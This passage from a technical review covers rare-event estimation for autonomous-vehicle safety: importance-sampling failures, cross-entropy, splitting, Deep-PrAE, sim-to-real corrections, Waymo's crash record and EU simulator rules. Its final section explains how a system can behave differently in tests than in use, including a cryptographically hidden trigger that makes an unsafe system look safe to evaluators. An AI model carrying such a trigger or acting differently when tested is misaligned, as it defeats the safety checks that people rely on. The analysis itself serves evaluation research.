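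$$a^{\top}(x-a)\ge 0$$

for at least one point $a$ in the set, and no point can be dropped. Geometrically, each $a$ covers the failures on the far side of a plane through $a$, at right angles to the line from the origin. The example has two dominating points, 4 and −3.6. If the evaluator centres half of the runs on each, 10,000 runs estimate μ with a relative standard error of about 2.5%. The correction costs almost nothing once the evaluator knows both points, but a black box doesn't reveal how many there are.

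### Why being right on average doesn't help

The estimate in the example is still right on average, because the proposal is positive everywhere. But the missing probability comes from runs that the proposal almost never samples.

A run at −3.6 would have an importance weight of $e^{22.4}$, or about 5.3 billion, so one such run among the 10,000 would raise the estimated "probability" to more than 500,000. Only about one experiment in 6.8 billion contains a run from the lower region, and the average estimate in those experiments is about 1.1 million. Dividing 1.1 million by 6.8 billion gives about 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is the missing probability. The average over all experiments is therefore correct, although practically every experiment gives an estimate six times too low.

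The true standard error of the estimate is about 24, even though a probability cannot exceed 1, while the evaluator calculates a standard error of about 7 × 10⁻⁷. The difference comes entirely from runs that the evaluator will never see.

Choi and Glynn (2025) analyse how accuracy changes as the number of runs grows in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations*. With too few runs, the estimator in effect estimates the probability of only the part of the failing region that the proposal can reach in that many runs. In their two-sided example, accuracy first improves and then levels off, because the unexplored side has become the main source of error. It improves again only when there are enough runs to reach that side.

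In the example with 4 and −3.6, the estimate remains about 83% too low from a few hundred runs to trillions. As the runs accumulate, an evaluator sees it settle just as a correct estimate would. Beyond about 7,500 runs, plain simulation has the smaller typical error.

### What the usual checks report

This system fails both above 4 and below −3.6, while a second system fails only above 4. If none of the 10,000 random draws falls below −3.6, both systems produce identical results. Any check calculated from these results must therefore give the same answer for both systems, even though the estimate is accurate for the second and six times too low for the first.

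The table shows typical values for several common checks. Some use only the failing runs, because only those contribute to the estimate, and others use the weights of all 10,000 runs.

| Check | Typical value | Warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Relative standard error | 2.1% | No |
| Effective sample size, failing runs | about 1,800 | No |
| Largest weight as a share of the total, failing runs | 0.1% | No |
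| Pareto $k$, failing runs | below 0 | No |
| Ten repeated trials | agree to within a few per cent | No |
| Effective sample size, all runs | about 10 | Yes |
| Largest weight as a share of the total, all runs | about a quarter | Yes |

The weakness of the standard error is general. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, prove that a small estimated variance is necessary for an accurate estimate but not sufficient. For any tolerance, there is a number of runs, the same for every problem, by which the estimated variance will very probably have fallen below that tolerance. Some problems need far more runs for an accurate estimate, so stopping once the estimated variance is below the tolerance will sometimes be too early. The proof shows this only in principle, because for a tolerance of 0.1 the number of runs is about 2 × 10³⁰³.

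The effective sample size measures how evenly the total weight is spread. *Advances in Importance Sampling* (2021) gives the usual formula, in which $\bar w_i$ is the weight of run $i$ divided by the sum of all weights:

$$\text{ESS}=\frac{1}{\sum_i \bar w_i^2}$$

It equals the number of runs if all weights are equal, and 1 if a single run has all the weight. *A principled stopping rule for importance sampling* (2021) considers it a reasonable way to judge a proposal distribution, but not the quality of a particular estimate, and the example shows why. Calculated over all runs, it is low because the proposal covers ordinary disturbances badly, which doesn't matter if those disturbances are safe. It would be just as low for the system that fails only above 4, where the estimate is fine.

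The Pareto check in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) also uses only the observed weights. It fits a curve to the largest weights and uses a number $k$ to measure how heavy their tail is. *Implicitly Adaptive Importance Sampling* (2019) cites 0.7 as the highest $k$ at which the estimate is still useful in practice. In the example, every failing run the evaluator sees has a weight of at most 0.00034, the weight at $x=4$, so there is no heavy tail to detect.

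Chatterjee and Diaconis propose checking the largest weight as a share of the total, averaged over repeated experiments, and suggest a limit such as 0.01. They also give a counterexample in which the proposal gives $N$ outcomes equal probability, but one of them has about half of the real probability. Until that outcome appears, all the observed weights are equal and the check detects no problem. The estimate is reliable only after many more than $N$ draws.

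These checks are still worth doing because they detect other mistakes. Suppose the system fails only above 4 and the evaluator centres the proposal too far out, on 8. Nearly all of 1,000 runs fail, but few land close to 4, where most real failures are, so the estimate is typically more than ten times too low. One run usually carries most of the weight, which puts the reported relative error above 80% and the effective sample size below 2. The checks work here because some runs reach the edge of the important region, whereas no run comes close to it in the two-sided example.

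Repeated trials help only if they search different regions. Ten trials with the same proposal have a chance of about 1.5 × 10⁻⁹ of reaching the lower region even once. A separate set of plain runs is a better check. If the estimate were right, 100,000 plain runs would produce about three failures on average, but the evaluator would see about 19. For a μ of 10⁻⁹, though, it would take about 19 billion plain runs to get 19 failures, and importance sampling is meant to avoid that much simulation.

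The low estimate is still useful as a lower bound. It is accurate for the upper region, so μ is at least about 3 × 10⁻⁵. That is enough to reject a system with a target of 10⁻⁶, but not to accept one with a target of 10⁻⁴.

### How cross-entropy and splitting miss a region

The evaluator in the example chose a bad proposal by hand. An automatic method can arrive at the same proposal if the safety score does not change as $x$ approaches the second region. Suppose the gap between two vehicles shrinks steadily as $x$ rises towards 4, so the score rises gradually. As $x$ falls, the score stays constant until −3.6, where a sensor cuts out, the car crashes and the score jumps.

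The cross-entropy method starts with a batch of 1,000 plain runs, and there is an 85% chance that none of them falls below −3.6. The proposal then moves up, and its chance of reaching the lower region drops to about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per run. It ends up near 4, as it would if the system had only the upper region. Even if the first batch contains one crash from the lower side, the proposal still moves up, because that crash is only one of the 100 or so most dangerous runs that determine the new centre. Delecki and colleagues' pendulum trials missed one direction of falling in the same way.

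Suppose splitting (subset simulation) uses levels at 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72 and 4, with 1,000 runs at each. In 85% of trials, the first level contains no crash from the lower side. The later Markov chains then start above 1.28 and would have to jump across almost five standard deviations of safe values to find one, so the estimate comes out near 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. In the remaining 15%, the first level contains at least one crash from the lower side. Because that run has already failed, it survives every level, and its copies make up a growing share of the sample. A single such crash gives an estimate of about 10⁻³, which is five times too high.

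These errors balance, so this estimator is also right on average. Repeated trials are more useful here than with importance sampling, because every trial begins with plain runs. Ten trials have an 80% chance of including at least one very high estimate. If the missed region had a probability of 10⁻⁹, that chance would be about one in 100,000.

Arief and colleagues tested cross-entropy and splitting on a problem with two normal disturbances and two dominating points, where μ was as low as 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴. With 30,000 runs, cross-entropy with a single normal proposal gave estimates that were consistently about 50% too low, while its reported error was mostly below 5%. Splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. Cross-entropy with two normal distributions gave good estimates, but an evaluator has to know that two are needed.

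A more flexible proposal doesn't always solve the problem. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) includes a system with five disturbances that fails whenever they lie outside a ball around the origin. Every point on the ball's surface is a dominating point, so there are infinitely many. Cross-entropy underestimated the failure probability with 25, 50 and 75 normal distributions in the proposal, though by less as more were added. With more than 20,000 runs, the reported errors were small enough to make these estimates look convincing.

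### When a missed region is harmless

*Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argues that covering every dominating point is often unnecessary. If the lower limit in the example is moved from −3.6 to −5, the lower region has a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, and missing it makes the estimate less than 1% too low. The true standard error with 10,000 runs is still about 12, so the estimator is useless judged by its variance, even though practically every experiment gives a good answer.

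Bai and colleagues therefore judge an estimator by how likely it is to come close to μ with a moderate number of runs. They prove that, by this standard, covering only the most significant dominating points is enough for a broad class of problems as failures become rarer. In the original example, a proposal centred on −3.6 misses the upper region, and the estimate is 17% too low. If both limits are doubled, to 8 and −7.2, missing the upper region makes the estimate only 0.2% too low.

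This matters for systems with hundreds of disturbances, where finding every dominating point may be infeasible. But the evaluator still has to find the most significant point and know that it is the most significant. In the original example, the evaluator had found the wrong point, and nothing in the runs showed the mistake. Bai and colleagues themselves warn about underestimation and recommend the traditional standard when finding all the points is feasible.

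### Deep-PrAE: a bound from above

To avoid underestimating μ, Arief and colleagues' method, Deep-PrAE, constructs a region that is certain to contain every failure and estimates the probability of that region instead. If the region is too large, the method overestimates μ, which is safer than underestimating it.

The method's conclusions are certain only under an assumption that Arief and colleagues call orthogonal monotonicity. The evaluator measures each disturbance so that larger values are more extreme, and assumes that if one combination of disturbances causes a failure, so does any combination in which every disturbance is at least as large. Then if a run with disturbances of 3 and 2 is safe, so is every run in the box where the first disturbance is between 0 and 3 and the second is between 0 and 2.

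The method has five steps:

1. Simulate a first set of runs with any method, including one that misses a failure mode, and record which runs fail.
2. Draw the box between the origin and each safe run. Everything outside these boxes might fail.
3. Train a neural network to separate safe runs from failures, and make it more cautious until everything it calls safe lies inside the boxes.
4. Find all the dominating points of the region that the network calls unsafe, by solving a series of optimisation problems.
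5. Draw disturbances from a mixture of normal distributions centred on these points, and estimate the probability of the unsafe region by importance sampling.

The last step needs no further simulation, because the network determines what counts as unsafe. Using the boxes directly would avoid the network, but their jagged outline produces many unnecessary dominating points. The final estimate still has sampling error, but it is guaranteed, with high probability, not to fall below μ by more than a small chosen fraction. This guarantee requires the distribution of disturbances to be known and to have no heavy tails.

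In the driving experiment, a car controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model follows a human driver for 60 seconds. The leading driver's throttle changes at random every four seconds, which gives 15 normally distributed disturbances. A run fails if the gap between the cars falls below zero. The researchers varied the following car's maximum deceleration, which was 2 m/s² at one setting.

Each method had 10,000 runs, and plain simulation produced no crashes. Splitting and cross-entropy with a single normal distribution both gave stable estimates, but these were lower than the estimates from two methods that were more flexible. Arief and colleagues conclude that the stable estimates were too low. This is likely, but there was no reference value to confirm it.

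They also report that Deep-PrAE needs only 1,000 runs, or about 400 seconds, to check whether the crash probability is below 10⁻⁸, compared with 3.7 months for plain simulation. The relative error with 1,000 runs is about 1%, but this measures how precisely the method calculates the bound, not how close the bound is to μ.

### A crosswalk breaks the assumption

Orthogonal monotonicity is plausible when one car follows another, because harder braking by the car in front usually makes a crash more likely. Arief and colleagues checked it by plotting crashes for pairs of the first five disturbances while holding the others fixed. The plots looked monotone but covered only ten of the 105 possible pairs, and the researchers describe the problem as close to monotone. The upper bound in this experiment is therefore not strictly guaranteed.

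The assumption does not hold in Corso and Kochenderfer's crosswalk scenario. If a sensor error is so large that the car never brakes, the car reaches the crosswalk after 2.99 seconds, when a pedestrian moving at constant speed is 0.49 metres past the middle of the lane. A car 1.8 metres wide extends 0.9 metres to each side, so it hits the pedestrian.

If the sensor error stays the same but the pedestrian accelerates at 0.5 m/s², the disturbance is more extreme, yet there is no collision. When the car arrives, the pedestrian is 2.72 metres past the middle and has cleared the car by about 1.8 metres. If the first set of runs includes this safe run, Deep-PrAE marks everything less extreme as safe, including the collision with the constant-speed pedestrian. The supposed upper bound can then fall below μ.

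Similarly, a push to the right may topple a pendulum unless a strong push to the left follows. Timing and compensation also matter in many traffic situations, so the assumption probably fails for much of what a self-driving car encounters. Arief and colleagues suggest training a mapping that converts such problems into monotone ones, but leave this to future work.

### Keeping part of the original distribution

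Another remedy makes no assumption about the shape of the failing region. The evaluator draws a share α of the runs from a distribution aimed at known failures, $s(\tau)$, and the rest from the disturbance model. With $p(\tau)$ as the density under the disturbance model, the proposal and its weights are

$$q(\tau)=\alpha\,s(\tau)+(1-\alpha)\,p(\tau),\qquad \frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\le\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

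When α is one half, no weight can exceed 2. In the two-sided example, this reduces the true standard error with 10,000 runs from 24 to about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. That is still about as large as μ, but the evaluator now has a 55% chance of seeing at least one failure in the missed region. Each such failure adds about 2 × 10⁻⁴ to the estimate, a jump that is hard to overlook. In the other 45% of experiments, the estimate stays near 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ and looks as reliable as before.

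For a system with many time steps, the evaluator has to choose between the two distributions once per run. If the evaluator chooses separately at each of 200 steps, the limit on the weight is 2 per step, or 2²⁰⁰ for the whole run, which is too high to give any protection.

Choi and Glynn show that such a mixture is roughly as accurate as the better of its two parts. In their two-sided example, adding plain runs therefore helps only once there are enough runs for plain simulation alone to be more accurate. Until then, the plain runs almost never fail, and each failure in the other half counts about twice as much as before. The evaluator loses some precision on the known region but gains limited protection against unknown ones.

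### Certifying a set of starting states

If the weights are limited, engineers can also calculate a confidence bound that is valid for a finite number of runs. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) use such a bound in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* to check sets of starting states from which a system should meet its requirements. Engineers often calculate these sets from a simplified model, so the paper tests how often the system fails from these states in a more realistic simulator.

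A first set of runs trains a Gaussian process to find where failures are concentrated. The second set comes from a mixture of that region and the original distribution. If $\bar Z$ is the importance-sampling estimate from $N$ runs and $\hat V$ the sample variance of the individual contributions, then with probability at least 1 − β

$$\mu\le\bar Z+\sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{N}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(N-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\alpha}$$

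The last term allows for failures that the runs may have missed. In the two-sided example, with 10,000 runs, α = 0.5 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 0.0018 if no run reaches the lower region. This is nine times the true value, but it is a valid upper bound in a case where the usual confidence interval was wrong.

One of the two tests used a quadrotor drone that had 12 state variables and had to stay within a range of heights for five seconds. With a million runs and β at one in a million, importance sampling gave an upper bound of 0.0138, and plain simulation gave 0.0143. A reference estimate from 100 million plain runs was 0.0137. The other test used an adaptive cruise control system with a failure probability of 0.00845. The importance sampling bound again approached the reference value faster than the bound from plain simulation.

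The guarantee requires independent runs, a correct test for failure, and densities that the evaluator can calculate for both distributions. The original distribution must also cover only starting states in the set. The guarantee still holds if the Gaussian process misses some failures, as it did in the drone test, but the bound is looser.

Both tests involved failure probabilities near 1%, and the advantage disappears for much rarer failures. An evaluator needs more than 8.6 billion runs to bring the last term of the formula below 10⁻⁹ with 95% confidence, however good the proposal is. Plain simulation needs about three billion runs without a failure. A sharper formula could reduce the 8.6 billion figure, but only the runs from the original distribution protect against a failure region that nobody suspected, and the 3/N rule of plain simulation still applies to those runs.

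## From a simulated probability to the real one

All the estimates so far concern a simulated system, but a regulator wants to know how often the real vehicle will fail. If $\mu_{\text{real}}$ is the failure probability in real operation and $\hat\mu$ is the estimate, the total error has two parts:

$$\hat\mu-\mu_{\text{real}}=\underbrace{(\hat\mu-\mu)}_{\text{sampling error}}+\underbrace{(\mu-\mu_{\text{real}})}_{\text{model error}}$$

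Adding simulation runs reduces sampling error but does not change model error, which comes from differences between the simulation and the real world.

Suppose the crosswalk simulation's μ of 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ is half the real value. Ten million runs give an estimate with a standard error of about 4%, and a billion runs reduce that to 0.4%. Both estimates are about 50% too low, and the extra runs only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value.

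### Where model error comes from

One source of error is the disturbance model. Engineers usually fit it to recorded sensor errors and traffic, which contain many ordinary values and very few of the extreme ones that cause failures.

The simulator's sensors and physics also differ from the real ones. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) lists lighting, surface textures, friction and contact between objects as typical differences for robot arms. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), a robot has trouble opening a drawer. Engineers rebuild the scene from the robot's logs and a scan, but the simulated robot approaches the drawer in the same way and opens it easily.

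Running more tests in a simplified simulator doesn't make up for its missing detail. In *SimFusion* (2026), a fast, simplified driving simulator completed the most tests but found the fewest failures. A slower, more detailed simulator found more failures in far fewer tests.

Other road users are harder to model than friction because they react to the car. Some simulations replay recorded traffic, so the other vehicles keep to their paths whatever the car does. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared this kind of simulation with one in which other vehicles react. For intersections, the two simulations had a correlation of only about 0.43 in how often the car came within one second of a collision.

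The last source of error is situations that nobody modelled. Suppose one real run in 10,000 involves a situation that the simulator never produces, and the car fails in 10% of those runs. This adds 10⁻⁵ to the real failure probability and nothing to the simulated one. Unmodelled situations usually make an estimate too low, while the other sources can make it too low or too high. Simulating OpenPilot without its radar, for example, probably made its estimated failure rate too high.

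### What a 10% error does to a rare probability

The probabilities of rare events are very sensitive to the disturbance model. Suppose a system fails when a normally distributed sensor error exceeds five modelled standard deviations. Under the model, the probability of this is 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. If the true standard deviation is 10% larger, the same threshold is 5/1.1 = 4.55 true standard deviations from the mean, and the probability is 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, more than nine times the modelled value.

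The effect is small for common events and grows quickly for rare ones:

| Threshold (modelled standard deviations) | Modelled probability | Probability with 10% more spread | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.182 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.0228 | 0.0345 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 3.19 × 10⁻³ | 2.4 |
| 4 | 3.17 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.38 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.4 |
| 5 | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.74 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.6 |
| 6 | 9.87 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.46 × 10⁻⁸ | 25 |

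A simulator can therefore match reality closely in everyday driving and still be wrong by a factor of ten about crashes.

The errors multiply when a failure needs several unlikely disturbances. In the crosswalk example, the chance of a position error above 1 metre was about 0.0008 per step. If the spread were 10% larger, the chance would be about 0.002, or 2.6 times higher. The probability of five such position errors in a row would then rise by a factor of 2.6⁵, or more than 100.

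Measuring the sensor more carefully helps only if the distribution has the assumed shape. At five standard deviations, a 1% error in the spread changes the estimated tail probability by about 26%. Estimating that probability to within 10% therefore requires knowing the spread to within about 0.4%, which takes roughly 34,000 measurements. Taking that many is feasible, but the estimate still relies on the errors being normally distributed far beyond the range of the data. Among 34,000 normal errors, the expected number above five standard deviations is 0.01.

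Suppose one reading in 10,000 comes from a faulty state in which the errors have three times the usual spread. The overall standard deviation rises by only 0.04%, but the chance of exceeding the threshold becomes about 5 × 10⁻⁶, nearly 18 times the modelled value. The 34,000 measurements would include about three faulty readings, and most of these would look ordinary.

### Why a general measure of distance doesn't help

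One might hope to measure how far the simulator is from reality and convert that into a limit on the model error. The usual measure is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under two distributions. Failure is one such event, so if the distance between simulated and real trajectories is τ,

$$|\mu-\mu_{\text{real}}|\le\tau$$

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) uses a version of this inequality to bound the error from testing on the wrong distribution.

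The inequality is correct but nearly useless for rare failures. Two normal distributions whose standard deviations differ by 10% have a total variation distance of about 0.046. For the system with a threshold of five standard deviations, the inequality therefore shows only that the real failure probability is below about 4.6%, which is almost 17,000 times the actual value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁶. With 600 independent disturbances, each with 10% more spread than modelled, the distance rises to about 0.9.

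The bound is informative only when τ is about as small as μ, and nobody can establish such a small distance without a huge amount of real data. For example, the real world might match the simulator exactly, except that with probability 10⁻⁹ per run something happens that the simulator never produces, and the car crashes. Both the distance and the model error are then 10⁻⁹. By the same calculation as for clean test runs, ruling out this possibility with 95% confidence takes about three billion real runs, which is enough data that an evaluator wouldn't need the simulator.

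A limit on the ratio of probability densities would be more useful. If no trajectory were more than twice as likely in reality as in the simulation, the real failure probability could be at most 2μ. But an evaluator would have to justify that limit for the most extreme trajectories, which have the least data. In the normal example, the ratio has no upper limit, because it keeps growing towards the tails.

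### Correcting a simulator with real tests

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 use a small number of real tests to correct the results of many simulations. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated tasks. The evaluator then runs 50 further tasks both in simulation and in reality, and the robot succeeds in 92% of the simulated attempts but 80% of the real ones. The simulator overstates the success rate by 12 percentage points, and subtracting this from the original 90% gives a corrected rate of 78%.

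In general, let $y_i$ be the real outcome of the $i$-th of $n$ paired tests, $g_i$ its simulated outcome, and $g'_j$ the outcomes of $k$ further simulations. The corrected estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-\beta g_i)+\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\beta g'_j$$

The robot example uses β = 1, which is the basic form of prediction-powered inference. The method of control variates instead chooses β to minimise the variance. If ρ is the correlation between real and simulated outcomes, the smallest possible variance is

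$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(y)}{n}\left(1-\frac{k}{k+n}\,\rho^2\right)$$

With many simulations and a correlation close to 1, almost all the variance disappears. With no correlation, the simulations contribute nothing.

Luo and colleagues used control variates to estimate the average distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections, pairing real driving logs with simulator reconstructions of the same scenes. The real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995, and 138 paired tests with 781 extra simulations were as precise as 807 real tests. For a four-legged robot's speed control, however, the correlation was only 0.07 and the variance fell by just 0.3%. Training a network to predict the real result from the simulated one raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance was still only about 6% lower than with real tests alone, partly because the training used up a quarter of the 200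 pairs.

The method assumes that all scenarios are independent draws from the conditions the system will meet in use. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that in practice, engineers often collect data on interesting or dangerous situations. Badithela and colleagues raise a second objection, that the estimated variance can be too small when there are few paired tests. The confidence interval then contains the true value less often than its stated confidence level.

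Badithela and colleagues' method, SureSim, combines prediction-powered inference with confidence intervals that are valid for any number of tests. In one experiment, a robot arm that had learned to put a tomato on a plate had to pick up about 120 objects. With 60 paired trials, 700 extra simulations and a correlation of 0.72, the width of the confidence interval for its average score fell from 0.187 to 0.16. Reaching that width without simulation would have taken about a third more real trials. More simulations would have helped little, because the 60 real trials limit how precisely the simulator's bias can be measured.

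In another experiment with a different control policy, the correlation was about −0.05 and SureSim did no better than real trials alone. The guarantee also requires the paired and the simulated objects to come from the same distribution. Here the extra simulated objects came from a separate online collection, so this requirement was only approximately met.

Pairing is often impossible, for instance when engineers can't reproduce the exact starting positions of a real test. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson et al., 2026) instead trains a neural network on data from simulations, earlier software versions or other countries to predict the result of a real test. It then uses real tests held out from training to correct the network's average error.

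In one case, the researchers had 200 test results for a new driving policy and 1,000 for each of five earlier versions. The earlier results reduced the variance by 38.4%, so the 200 tests were as informative as about 325. The "real" result in this case was a detailed simulation. For a policy trained in the United States and tested on recordings from Germany, the reduction was 15% to 20%. The method still needs test scenarios from the conditions of actual use, and its confidence intervals are only approximate for small samples.

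Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, remove the need for the simulator to be any good. Their method tests every candidate value $c$ for the real average by betting against it:

1. Start with a wealth of 1 for each candidate.
2. Before each real test, use a collection of simulators to choose a stake λ.
3. Run the test. If the outcome is $y$, multiply the wealth by $1+\lambda(y-c)$.
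4. Give more influence to the simulators that predicted the outcome well, and repeat.
5. Reject any candidate whose wealth reaches 20.

If $c$ is the true average, the bets are fair and the wealth has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The remaining candidates therefore form a valid 95% confidence interval, whatever the quality of the simulators. The evaluator can also stop testing at any time without invalidating the interval, which is not true of an ordinary interval. Good simulators lead to better stakes, so wrong candidates drop out sooner. Chen and Weng report intervals about 52% narrower than those of competing methods, or about 32% narrower with at most 30 real tests. The real tests must still be independent draws from the conditions of use.

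### Why these corrections don't reach rare crashes

These savings are valuable for estimating an average distance or a success rate, but much too small for estimating a failure probability of 10⁻⁵. Both *Sim2Val* and *X4Val* leave rare, extreme outcomes to future work.

When crashes are rare and equally probable in simulation and reality, a correlation of 0.9 between real and simulated crashes means that the simulator reproduces about 90% of the individual real crashes. By the variance formula, this correlation reduces the number of real tests needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − 0.81), or about five. Estimating a probability of 10⁻⁵ to within 10% would still take about 1.9 million real runs instead of ten million.

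A few hundred paired tests would probably produce no crashes, so the correction would be zero, as if the simulator were perfect. A confidence bound allows for failures that so few tests could miss. The real failure probability is at most μ plus the probability that a run fails in reality but not in simulation. If this never happens in $n$ paired tests, its probability is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence, or about 2% for 138 tests.

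The betting method has the same limit. To stop the wealth from ever becoming negative, the stake can't go below $-1/(1-c)$. A real run without a failure therefore multiplies the wealth by at most $1/(1-c)$. After $n$ clean runs, the method can reject a candidate only if

$$(1-c)^n\le\frac{1}{20}$$

This is the same condition as for $n$ clean runs without a simulator. Even a perfect simulator can't reduce the upper bound further, because only real outcomes count as evidence in this method.

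Real tests can still check the things that lead to a crash, such as braking distances, sensor errors and the gaps between vehicles, because every run produces useful data on them. Using these data to estimate a crash probability requires assuming that the simulator is also right about the extremes. *Physical AI* adds that any such correction applies only to the policy and conditions for which engineers measured it, so they have to check it again after a software update.

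### What a robotaxi fleet's record can check

A large fleet produces far more real data than any test programme. Waymo published the record of its 271 million driverless miles on 24 September 2026. Its data page compares its crash rates, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from the published rates and differences, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals for a count of that size.

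| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Range | Expected at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 180 | 155–208 | about 1,020 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | about 80 | 63–100 | about 440 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 3–14 | 93 |
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | 0.6–9 | about 58 |

The record is therefore precise enough to check a simulated injury crash rate to within about 15%. It also shows that the serious-injury crash rate is well below that of human drivers, but the upper end of the range is 14 times the lower end. Predictions of one serious crash and of eight would both be consistent with the data.

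The crosswalk simulation illustrates such a check. With two encounters an hour, it implied one collision in about 212,000 miles, or about 1,280 in 271 million miles. If that simulation were meant to describe Waymo's cars, seven pedestrian injuries would be strong evidence against it. The evaluator would still have to find out whether the error was in μ or in the assumed number of encounters.

Results for single cities are weaker. Waymo reports no serious crashes in Los Angeles or Atlanta. In Los Angeles, it drove 67 million miles, so the rate is below about 0.045 per million miles with 95% confidence, compared with a human rate of 0.15. In Atlanta, it drove only 8.6 million miles, so the upper bound is 0.35, which is higher than the human rate of 0.22. A fleet that crashed at the human rate would have a 15% chance of no serious crashes over Atlanta's 8.6 million miles.

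The record of 271 million miles is still too short to check the rate of fatal crashes, because even at the human rate it would include only about three deaths.

The figures also leave out some conditions. The human benchmark excludes freeways, and Waymo notes that the cities in the data have no appreciable snowfall. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) warns that the failure rate, which such calculations usually assume is constant, may change when the software or the environment does.

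Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers involves further choices. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for unreported crashes but makes no such correction for serious injuries. It adjusts for where its cars drive but not for the time of day. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, also compared the two over 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. Clubic reports that the IIHS found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile for Waymo, close to the company's own figure of 82%. In Austin, however, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers.

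According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), the institute's president said that the current data collection system isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously. Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, objected that summary figures can hide unusual cases. His objection matters for checking a simulator because errors that cancel out can produce a correct total. Comparing types of crash is a stricter test. Waymo's injury crashes fell by 96% at intersections but by only 48% in rear-end collisions, and a good simulator should reproduce that difference.

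### What regulators require of a simulator

Regulators accept simulated tests only with evidence that the simulator is credible. In the EU, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets out the requirements for approving fully automated vehicles. They follow a framework from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which develops international vehicle regulations. The framework covers five properties:

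- what the simulation can do and what risks its use involves
- how accurately it reproduces real data
- whether its data and algorithms are sound
- what training and management its use requires
- whether it suits the intended assessment

The manufacturer has to document the simulator's assumptions and limits, check the software for errors and compare its output with physical tests. It also has to identify the parameters that affect the results most, estimate the uncertainty in the inputs and in the model itself, and allow a suitable safety margin. The manufacturer chooses measures and thresholds of agreement for the intended use and justifies them to the approval authority. The framework doesn't set one numerical standard for all simulators.

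These requirements deal with the main sources of model error, but physical tests mostly check ordinary behaviour. If 100 physical tests agree with the simulator about whether the car crashes, the probability of a disagreement could still be about 3%.

The analysis of influential parameters is probably more useful for rare failures. An evaluator can repeat the estimate with a 10% larger sensor error, a more erratic pedestrian or errors that persist for several steps, and report how much μ changes. With importance sampling, the evaluator can often reuse the same runs and recalculate each weight with the new disturbance model in the numerator. The new weights may be more uneven, so the estimate can become less precise. If plausible disturbance models give values of μ between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵, that range is more informative than a 5% standard error for any one model.

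### Systems that behave differently in tests

Even if a simulator reproduces the road perfectly, the estimated failure probability can be wrong if the system behaves differently in tests than in use. This can happen without any intention to deceive. A perception network may react to a feature of rendered images that real cameras never produce, or a dangerous response may depend on a cue that is rare in tests and common in use.

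Srivastava studies the second case. The cue, or trigger, appears in at most a share ε of tests but at least a share δ of real operation. Without the trigger, a safe system and an unsafe one behave identically. With it, their behaviour is completely different, and the expected loss differs by $L$. The evaluator draws $N$ independent tests from the test distribution and sees only the outputs. For any method of estimating the real risk, the expected error for at least one of the two systems is then at least

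$$\frac{\delta L}{4}(1-\varepsilon)^N$$

If $N\varepsilon$ is at most 1/6, this is at least $5\delta L/24$.

One of Srivastava's examples is a car that engineers rarely test in snow. Suppose snow appears in one test in 10,000, a safe car never fails, and an unsafe car fails in 1% of snowy runs but never otherwise. There is a 90% chance that 1,000 tests include no snow, in which case both cars produce the same results. For someone who always drives in snow, the real failure probabilities are 0 and 1%. By the formula, any estimate from these tests has an expected error of at least 0.2 percentage points for one of the cars.

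The remedy in this example is simple, because an engineer who thinks of snow can simulate more of it. Srivastava therefore also considers evaluators who choose each test freely, based on earlier results. The proof scatters the triggers in such a way that every new test has the same chance ε of hitting one, and no earlier result gives a hint. The error is then at least

$$\frac{\varepsilon L}{4}(1-N\varepsilon)$$

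in the worst case, or at least $7\varepsilon L/32$ if $N\varepsilon$ is at most 1/8. This limit is much lower, because it contains ε instead of δ. However, it also applies to the faster estimators, such as cross-entropy and subset simulation. If the system fails whenever it meets a trigger and never otherwise, ε is essentially the failure probability. With fewer than 1/(8ε) runs, no black-box method can then guarantee an expected error below about 22% of ε. Faster methods succeed on real vehicles because near misses usually lead towards failures, and these triggers have no near misses.

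If each random test has probability ε = 0.001 of hitting a trigger, it takes 2,996 tests to find the trigger with 95% probability. A deliberately hidden trigger can be far harder to find. Srivastava describes a system that is unsafe in every real run because its surroundings supply a secret key. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, an evaluator without the key has almost no chance of telling this system from a safe one in any practical amount of computing time.

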